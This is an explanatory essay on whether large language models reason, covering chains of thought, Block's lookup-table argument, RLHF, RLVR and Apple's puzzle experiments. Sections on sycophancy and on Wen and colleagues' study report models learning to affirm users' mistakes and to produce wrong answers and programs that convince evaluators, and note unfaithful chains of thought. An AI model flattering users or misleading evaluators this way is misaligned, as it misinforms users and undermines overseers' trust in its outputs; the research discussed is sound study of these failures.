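# Whether large language models reason or only write reasoning-like text, and what happens when a program executes what they write

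## What does a language model produce, and what would count as reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. They then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks approve. Since 2024, the leading models have written out long stretches of working before answering a hard question, and the companies that sell them call this reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the word fits. The question matters in practice because other programs now execute much of what these models write.

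### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token on the list, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

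Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special marker that ends the reply.

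Given the prompt "17 × 24 =", the network might assign "408" a probability of 0.9, "418" a probability of 0.04, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. With the same network and prompt, the program would then print the right product nine times in ten on average and something else the rest of the time, because nothing in the procedure checks the arithmetic.

Each step also needs nothing from earlier steps except the text so far. (Programs do store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the text.) So once the model has written "17 × 20 = 340", the next step can take 340 as an input instead of working it out again. This is one plausible reason models do better when they write out their working. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers in 2022 improved models' answers to simple logic and maths problems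 by putting worked examples in the prompt, or just by asking the model to think "step by step". The text between the question and the final answer is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought unprompted. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so users may see only a tidied summary.

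*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the whole process as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$: from a prompt $x$ and a context $C$, the model $\mathcal{M}$ produces intermediate text $T$ and an answer $A$. Folding the context into the prompt and spelling out the order of generation gives

$$P(T, A \mid x) = P(T \mid x)\; P(A \mid x, T)$$

The program draws the chain first, then draws the answer with the chain as part of its input. This procedure is the same whether the second factor changes sharply or hardly at all when $T$ changes, so it doesn't determine how much the answer depends on the chain.

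An interpreter is any program that parses a model's output and executes it, such as a Python runtime or a command shell. If a model writes `print(17*24)` and a Python runtime executes it, the runtime prints 408 regardless of how the model came to write that line.

### What the two sides claim

Nobody in the dispute denies that reasoning models get more hard problems right than their predecessors, but they disagree about why. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The training text contains enormous numbers of worked solutions. He thinks the chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a suitable answer more likely, much as a person mumbles words to jog a memory, and that it barely matters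 what the words are. He also finds it implausible that a model would describe its own steps before giving the solution, because for a system trained this way, describing the steps is much harder than guessing the solution.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. About a mathematical proof by one of the company's models, he said that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

I think the defence is stronger without the comparison to humans. A child also learns long multiplication from worked examples, and nobody concludes from this that the child is not really multiplying.

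If training can give a network a general procedure for multiplication, then "it is a learned pattern" and "it reasons" are both true. Whether a network reasons depends on which patterns it has learned: particular answers, the look of a worked solution, or a method.

Sceptics also make a narrower argument in print than "it's only pattern matching". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) set aside human-likeness as too hard to define. They ask whether the prompt and the chain of thought lead to the solution in some logical way, or only shift the probabilities of the next token.

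### Four things "it reasons" can mean

Three replies to "What is 17 × 24?" help to pull the meanings apart.

- The model writes "408" at once, from memory.
- It writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408".
- It writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, so 17 × 24 = 408".

In the weakest sense, "it reasons" means that the answer is correct. All three replies meet this standard, and a program can check them by looking only at the last number.

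Under a stricter definition, reasoning means producing a valid chain, in which each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The reply containing 68 passes, the reply containing 78 fails, and the bare "408" has no chain to judge. Validity is a property of the text, so readers can check it by hand but can learn little from it about the process that produced the text. A model could reproduce a valid chain line by line from its training data.

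To judge the process, we can test whether the chain had a causal role, meaning that changing or removing a step changes the answer. An experimenter can take the valid chain, replace 68 with 98, and let the model continue. The step mattered if the model now ends with 438, but not if it still ends with 408. A faithful chain must also state the factors that determined the answer. Suppose the prompt had included the remark "my teacher got 408", and the model's answer depended on it. A chain that showed only the multiplication would then be valid but unfaithful. Experiments on real chains of thought have found both steps that did not affect the answer and chains that omitted factors that did.

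The steps in the reply with 78 in it lead to 418, but its final answer is 408. The model may have recalled 408 and not used the steps at all. Or the network may have given "68" a high probability, but the random draw landed on "78", and the network then still computed the product correctly from the question. Or two errors may have cancelled, a wrong product and then a wrong sum. We can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right. The wrong step also doesn't show that the rest of the chain went unused, since the model may still have used the 340 to reach its answer.

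A right answer also makes such a step easier to miss. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports an experiment on reasoning models that evaluate written solutions. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to separate valid from invalid reasoning. In the training solutions, the reasoning and answer were either both valid or both invalid. On solutions with invalid reasoning but a valid answer, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%. This is a reason to be cautious about using one model to certify another's chain of reasoning, but it does not explain why a model writes "78", because the models were evaluating solutions rather than writing their own.

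In the remaining sense, a model reasons if its procedure also works on changed problems. A model that has a method for 17 × 24 should also get 17 × 26 = 442, and perhaps 1,743 × 2,486 = 4,333,098. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that the goal is a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. That is the right standard for many uses, but a pocket calculator meets it and few would say that a calculator reasons, so the standard leaves out part of what people mean by the word.

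### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no run of good replies, however long, can settle how the replies were produced. He was arguing against the view, inspired by the Turing Test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of typed remarks. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

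Block imagined a machine that converses with a judge for an hour by looking up its replies. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A very large team of programmers lists them and records on tape every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour ends. The machine has a sensible response to whatever the judge types, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark on the tape.

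The tape in Block's machine holds "408" as a response to "What is 17 × 24?", along with the working in case the judge asks for it. It also holds the answer to 17 × 26. Drew McDermott (2013) noted in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the machine would also have to store pauses, because a person needs longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Within the hour-long test, the machine can therefore give correct answers, show valid chains of reasoning and handle changed problems without multiplying anything. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produces it.

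From the outside, the machine resembles a language model because it takes in the text so far and returns a continuation, but Block's argument does not settle whether language models are intelligent. He did not require human-like processing, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds worked by different mechanisms. He also wrote that if designers equip a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving, the intelligence it exhibits is its own and not theirs. Whether his argument applies to a language model therefore depends on whether training has left the model with something like the machine's tape or something like these general methods.

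McDermott doubted even the claim that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster. Someone could generate the table automatically by applying program transformations to a working computational model of a mind, and he saw no reason to deny this optimised version any mental states one would grant the original model.

The more common reply is that no such table could exist. Block himself assumed $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation of a hundred sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the table only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That possibility is much less of a worry for someone assessing an actual machine.

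The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how weak. If a store of radius $r$ holds $\alpha r^3$ bits and conversation runs at $\beta$ bits per second, a table can cover a conversation of length

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

Shieber assumed that the store fills the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube roughly $10^{-35}$ metres on a side), and that speech carries about 16.7 bits per second. The table could then cover 37 seconds of conversation, or 27 after allowing for the time signals take to cross the store. A universe ten times as old would add less than a second, because each further second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

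That rules out the pure table. An earlier paper, Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), explains how a sample of behaviour can support a claim about a general capacity. If darts thrown at random at a board keep landing on red, most of the board is probably red. Likewise, if a machine can solve fewer than half of the problems in some large space, the chance that it solves more than three quarters of $k$ randomly drawn problems is below $e^{-k/16}$, or about 1 in 500 for a hundred problems and 1 in $10^{27}$ for a thousand.

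A model could easily store the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a correct product such as "408" is almost no evidence that it has a method for multiplying. But there are $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, or about eighty million for every parameter of a trillion-parameter network. A model that got nearly all of a thousand random ten-digit products right without a calculator would have to contain some compact way of computing them.

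The argument has two limits when applied to real models. First, it holds only if the problems are drawn at random, but people wrote most test problems, often in the style of earlier ones, and the training text may contain very similar problems. Second, ruling out a complete table does not establish a general method. Block himself suggested that a hybrid, a modest store of conversations plus a bag of tricks, might do as well in the test as most people would. Approximate retrieval is a hypothesis of roughly this intermediate kind, and Shieber's calculation does not rule it out. Success over a wide range of problems is therefore strong evidence against rote memory, but how strongly it supports a general procedure depends on how much the problems differ from anything in the training data.

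### Wishful names

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that researchers gave to pieces of their programs. A programmer who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute extended the complaint to benchmarks. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, a program scores well, and the press reports that computers read better than people.

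The terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning model" suggest that the model thinks or reasons. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer "intermediate tokens", and they use the word "aha" to argue their case. The Chinese company DeepSeek had described the word's appearance in the middle of its R1 model's chains as an "aha moment". The critics object that a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of mental state, whereas the model's next step differs from the previous one only by one more token in the input. They are right that the word isn't evidence of a realisation, but something in the network's computation made "aha" probable at that point, and renaming the token doesn't explain what it was.

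The blog post *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless* (2025) argues that the debate is meaningless until someone defines reasoning, and that "reasoning" models are just models that generate more tokens before the final answer. By that standard, the reply containing "17 × 4 = 78" counts as reasoning as much as any other. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) finds that dictionary-style definitions do not help much, because they come down to something like "thinking about something in a logical manner", which leaves "thinking" undefined. Unlike the blog post, it treats formulating the question well as a task for AI research, though it notes that others will be content if a system seems to reason and gives more correct outputs.

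The complaint about definitions is fair when people argue over the word "reasoning" alone, but it has much less force against someone who says which property they mean. For example, an experimenter can change 68 to 98 in the middle of a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes or stays at 408, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the process reasoning.

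## How do training text and human feedback shape what a model says?

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of existing text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people would probably prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards final answers that pass an automatic check. In their standard forms, none of these stages checks whether the steps in a chain of thought are valid.

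### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, developers run the network over existing text and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. Suppose a page reads "17 × 24 = 408". If the network gave "408" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.04 it would add 3.2.

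This formula has no term for truth. If nine in ten such lines in the training text correctly give 408 and the tenth gives 418, the network gets the lowest average loss by giving 408 a probability of 0.9 and 418 a probability of 0.1. It can lower its loss further by using the context to tell a textbook from a pupil's failed homework, but on the homework that means predicting the mistakes. In worked solutions too, the loss falls when the network predicts the line that the writer wrote next, whether or not that line follows logically from the one before.

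### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model stitches words together according to statistics about how they combine, without reference to what they mean. In their view, the training data contain only the form of language, and nothing in training gives a model what a human writer has, which is something to communicate and a picture of the world and the reader. Readers automatically attribute meaning and intent to fluent text, so the coherence they find in a model's output comes partly from them. By the same argument, a worked solution in a chain of thought can look like reasoning because the reader fills in the logic.

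The point about readers is hard to dispute, but the step from the training objective to the mechanism is weaker. The objective explains where a behaviour came from, because training kept the parameters that predicted well, but it doesn't determine how those parameters produce their predictions. On the line "17 × 24 =", a network that has stored the product and one that multiplies get the same loss.

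This reply doesn't show that any particular network has learned to multiply. It also doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since someone can follow a procedure for manipulating numerals without knowing what they count. A model could carry out a valid inference even if Bender and colleagues are right that it doesn't understand its text.

### Which documents a reasoning answer depends on

Besides studying the training objective, researchers can look for the training documents that made a given answer more likely. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the probability of an answer would change if one document counted for slightly more in training. To check the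 method, they removed high-influence documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Absence from the sample does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning. A search of part of the sample found documents containing intermediate results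 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank in the top 500.

The documents that did rank high often described a method. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. That pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

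This is good evidence that the models were not retrieving stored answers, at least for easy mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they learned a method rather than the look of a worked solution, because the influence scores cover the whole reply, including the working, and Ruis and colleagues found that some of the correlation came from the formatting of the steps. They also searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rarer, more influential documents. They thought this unlikely for such simple sums, but described their results as evidence rather than proof.

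*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that first training a model on abstract, structured data with no subject matter improves its later training on language, code or mathematics. This would be surprising if the later training stored only phrases and facts, though the result doesn't show which documents a finished model relies on.

### Rewarding what raters prefer

A pretrained model continues text, and a continuation isn't always a useful reply. RLHF begins with people comparing pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score $r$, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is

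$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores therefore means that raters choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

In the last step, developers adjust the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the new distribution over replies and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the old one. The KL term measures how far they differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference. If training could choose the probabilities freely, the best choice would be

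$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose a user writes "I make 17 × 24 = 418, is that right?" The model answers "No, it's 408" with probability 0.6 and "Yes, well done" with probability 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the reward model gives the agreeable reply 1 and the blunt one 0, the agreeable reply gains a factor of $e^{2} \approx 7.39$:

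$$\frac{0.4 \times 7.39}{0.4 \times 7.39 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 0.83$$

Training did not reduce the model's knowledge of arithmetic, but the model now confirms the wrong product five times in six. If a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers by a fixed rule, gives the reward of 1 to the correct reply instead, the same optimisation raises that reply's probability from 0.6 to about 0.92.

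### Sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why models affirm users' false beliefs more often after RLHF. With mild optimisation, agreement increases when the reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons while the average reward still favours correction. Suppose they favour the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it 99% of the time in the tenth. Reward depends on log-odds, so the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, and the average reward slightly favours correction.

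Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, sampled 64 replies to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

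So the reward favoured correction on most prompts, and RLHF doesn't always push towards flattery. The replies were also somewhat artificial, because the model was following instructions about which side to take. But the second test shows the mechanism working in both directions, which is better evidence than a rise in sycophancy after training would be alone.

The same analysis implies that a model's confidence offers some protection. In the worked example, if the agreeable reply had started at 0.01 instead of 0.4, it would have risen only to about 0.07. But that protection depends on $\beta$, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the same reply would have risen to more than 0.99.

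They propose subtracting just enough from the reward to stop agreement from increasing. In the example, a penalty of 1 on the agreeable reply returns it to 0.4, so the model is as sycophantic as it was before training. They proved that this correction departs least from ordinary RLHF, but they did not test it. It also requires a program that can reliably recognise agreement.

### Wrong answers that convince

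A wrong answer can win approval by agreeing with the user or by arguing persuasively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Paid evaluators then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers tried two reward models in the question-answering task.

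The evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the two question-answering rewards, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Some of the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

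Later work casts doubt on the question-answering half of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran one of its two set-ups with the original code. The code cut each story from several thousand tokens to a few hundred, and they estimate that this left 86–88% of the examples without the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. In their re-run, the trained model picked the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

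They then gave both networks the full story, switched to a newer model and had it write out its working. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the story again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. So the cuts account for the failure to learn, and the newer model or the written working may explain why accuracy didn't fall.

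The original team defended the set-up in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique. They wrote that many training frameworks cut long inputs, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater with no time to read it. That may be so, but their paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither feature. If the score can't depend on whether an answer is true, the exponent in the formula reflects only how the answer sounds, and training can amplify only that.

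The programming result is more reliable. In that experiment, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. Chandna and colleagues found that inputs had been cut in about a third of the problems, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the faults fixed, so how much ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing has not been measured.

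### Rewarding answers that pass a check

RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the verifier compares the answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, sometimes with a small bonus for correct formatting. Flattery does not increase the reward. The parrots argument of 2021 also applies less well to RLVR, because the training signal no longer comes only from what people wrote.

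The reward depends only on the final answer. Kambhampati and colleagues describe training as making sequences that end in correct answers more likely, with no guarantee that the steps are correct. A valid chain with a slip in the last line gets no reward, while one that contains "17 × 4 = 78" but ends in the correct answer, 408, gets the full reward. Training then makes that whole sequence more likely, including the false step.

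Rewarding only the final answer may still favour valid steps indirectly. Suppose half of a model's chains are valid, and that valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 30%. Three quarters of the rewarded chains are then valid, compared with half of all chains. The effect weakens when a model can guess or recall the answer. A chain can also be valid without stating what determined the answer, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning rewards stating it.

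### Does RLVR add abilities?

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k. An experimenter lets the model attempt a problem $k$ times and counts it as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in one of every hundred attempts on average, it scores 1% on that problem under pass@1 and 92% under pass@256. Pass@$k$ shows what a model can produce at all when $k$ is large, and what a user usually gets when $k = 1$.

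Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

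A toy case shows how this can happen. A model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce more efficiently, but doesn't give it new ones. They contrasted this with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written chains. A distilled model beat its starting model at every $k$ they tried.

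One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. In 256 attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number, a model will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the chain is also correct, and by that measure finds gains from RLVR at every $k$. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains for the hardest grade-school problems that the starting model solved, and 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain. The sample is small, but the starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain some of the pattern in mathematics but little of it in code.

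The fall at large $k$ also conflicts with the formula for the optimum. With a perfect verifier, that formula raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem, so pass@k should never fall. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the fall to limited sampling on problems that the starting model rarely solves. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and training samples eight, there is an 85% chance that all eight are wrong, and the model can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears. If this explanation is right, the loss of coverage is a defect of the training procedure, and we can infer little from it about what RLVR could teach.

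*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that RLVR does make new problems solvable. It tracked individual problems during training and found that some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. Others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains in the total. Restricting training to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model often solved already could lower pass@256.

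*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves gives it no reward to learn from. Its remedy is a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves skills a model already has, and that this lets the model solve longer problems because errors compound over many steps. On a 50-step problem, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, and will almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. At 95% per step, it succeeds once in 13. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before training.

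Bangera and Gupta (2026) also argue, in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, that RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on grade-school mathematics. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the model had the knowledge from the start. This is true for most of the problems, but the rise in pass@256 is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and such a rise is usually read as evidence of new ability, though here it is slight.

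The researchers also planted mistakes in worked problems and trained probes on the network's internal activity to detect them. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, so RLVR had not given this model a clearer internal signal of errors. But accuracy had risen by only three points, so there may have been little change to detect.

The main reason for caution about these findings is model size. The largest starting model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether more RLVR training would eventually make a model surpass the one it started from. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings from small open models may not apply to the leading commercial ones. A company could settle the question for its own model by running the versions from before and after RLVR on the same hard problems, a few hundred attempts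 each, and publishing the two curves.

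## Do models fail when a familiar problem is changed?

A model that uses a method to solve 17 × 24 should also be able to solve 17 × 26, while one that relies on having seen the first problem should do worse on the second. Researchers test this by changing a problem's surface details, keeping the reasoning it needs the same, and checking whether accuracy drops.

In 2024, researchers at Apple built a test called GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in grade-school word problems. The models of the time scored lower even when only the numbers changed. Earlier "counterfactual" tests kept the method but changed a convention, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. Accuracy fell on those too. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same designs.

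Accuracy may fall simply because the new version is harder, or by chance. A model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run will often score 76 or 84 on a set of 100, so a drop of a few points means little.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study in this line changes a problem's size and leaves its rules alone. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models had scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants had scored higher. One possible reason is that the 2024 problems had found their way into the training data. With a puzzle, an experimenter can set the difficulty exactly and check every move with a simulator. The team used four:

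- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. They swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
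- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be in the company of another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions solved more. Accuracy eventually fell to zero for both, though at larger sizes for the reasoning versions. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255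 moves.

The reasoning chains grew longer with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was close to collapse, and then, oddly, they got shorter, although most replies were far below the token limit. This decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The Decoder, a news site, describes the same pattern in a New York University study, where reasoning models applying the rules of formal grammars wrote fewer intermediate steps as the problems got harder.

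Shojaee and colleagues also used the simulator to check the candidate solutions inside Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early and wrong ones followed. On medium puzzles, the wrong ones came first. On puzzles beyond the point where accuracy collapsed, the chains contained no correct solution.

When researchers wrote out the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They later did the same for Checker Jumping, and the collapse again came at about the same size as before. Following a procedure ought to be much easier than finding one, so this result most weakened the idea that the model has a general method.

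The number of moves a puzzle required did not reliably predict its difficulty. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that worked examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web. This explanation fits the hypothesis of approximate retrieval, but they could not check it without access to the training data.

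### The objections, and what survived them

Within days, Lawsen (2025) correctly pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple team had scored models as failing on those cases. The team removed the cases from a revised version and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs.

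Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit allows for 12 disks but not 13. The revised version drops everything above 12 disks. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the full list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models stop before they reach the limit. In one reply to a Tower of Hanoi prompt, a model had written that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

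Early stopping may explain some short chains, but it does not explain wrong moves. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. If a model could produce the correct sequence and had only stopped early, every move it wrote would have been correct.

His other evidence was that the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He called these tests preliminary, and writing a program that produces the moves is different from producing them directly. He was also right that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than one of any length, though the checker accepted solutions of any length.

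A collapse can also look more dramatic than the change behind it. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving $n$ disks is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the chance of finishing without an error is 53% for six disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. The model is equally reliable on every move, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right.

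This explains the shape of the Tower of Hanoi curve, but not every result. A model with the same reliability would solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle about nine times in ten, but the tested models mostly failed it. Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, and it still collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random draws. So the network gave its highest score to a wrong token at some points in the puzzle, and unlucky draws don't explain all the wrong moves.

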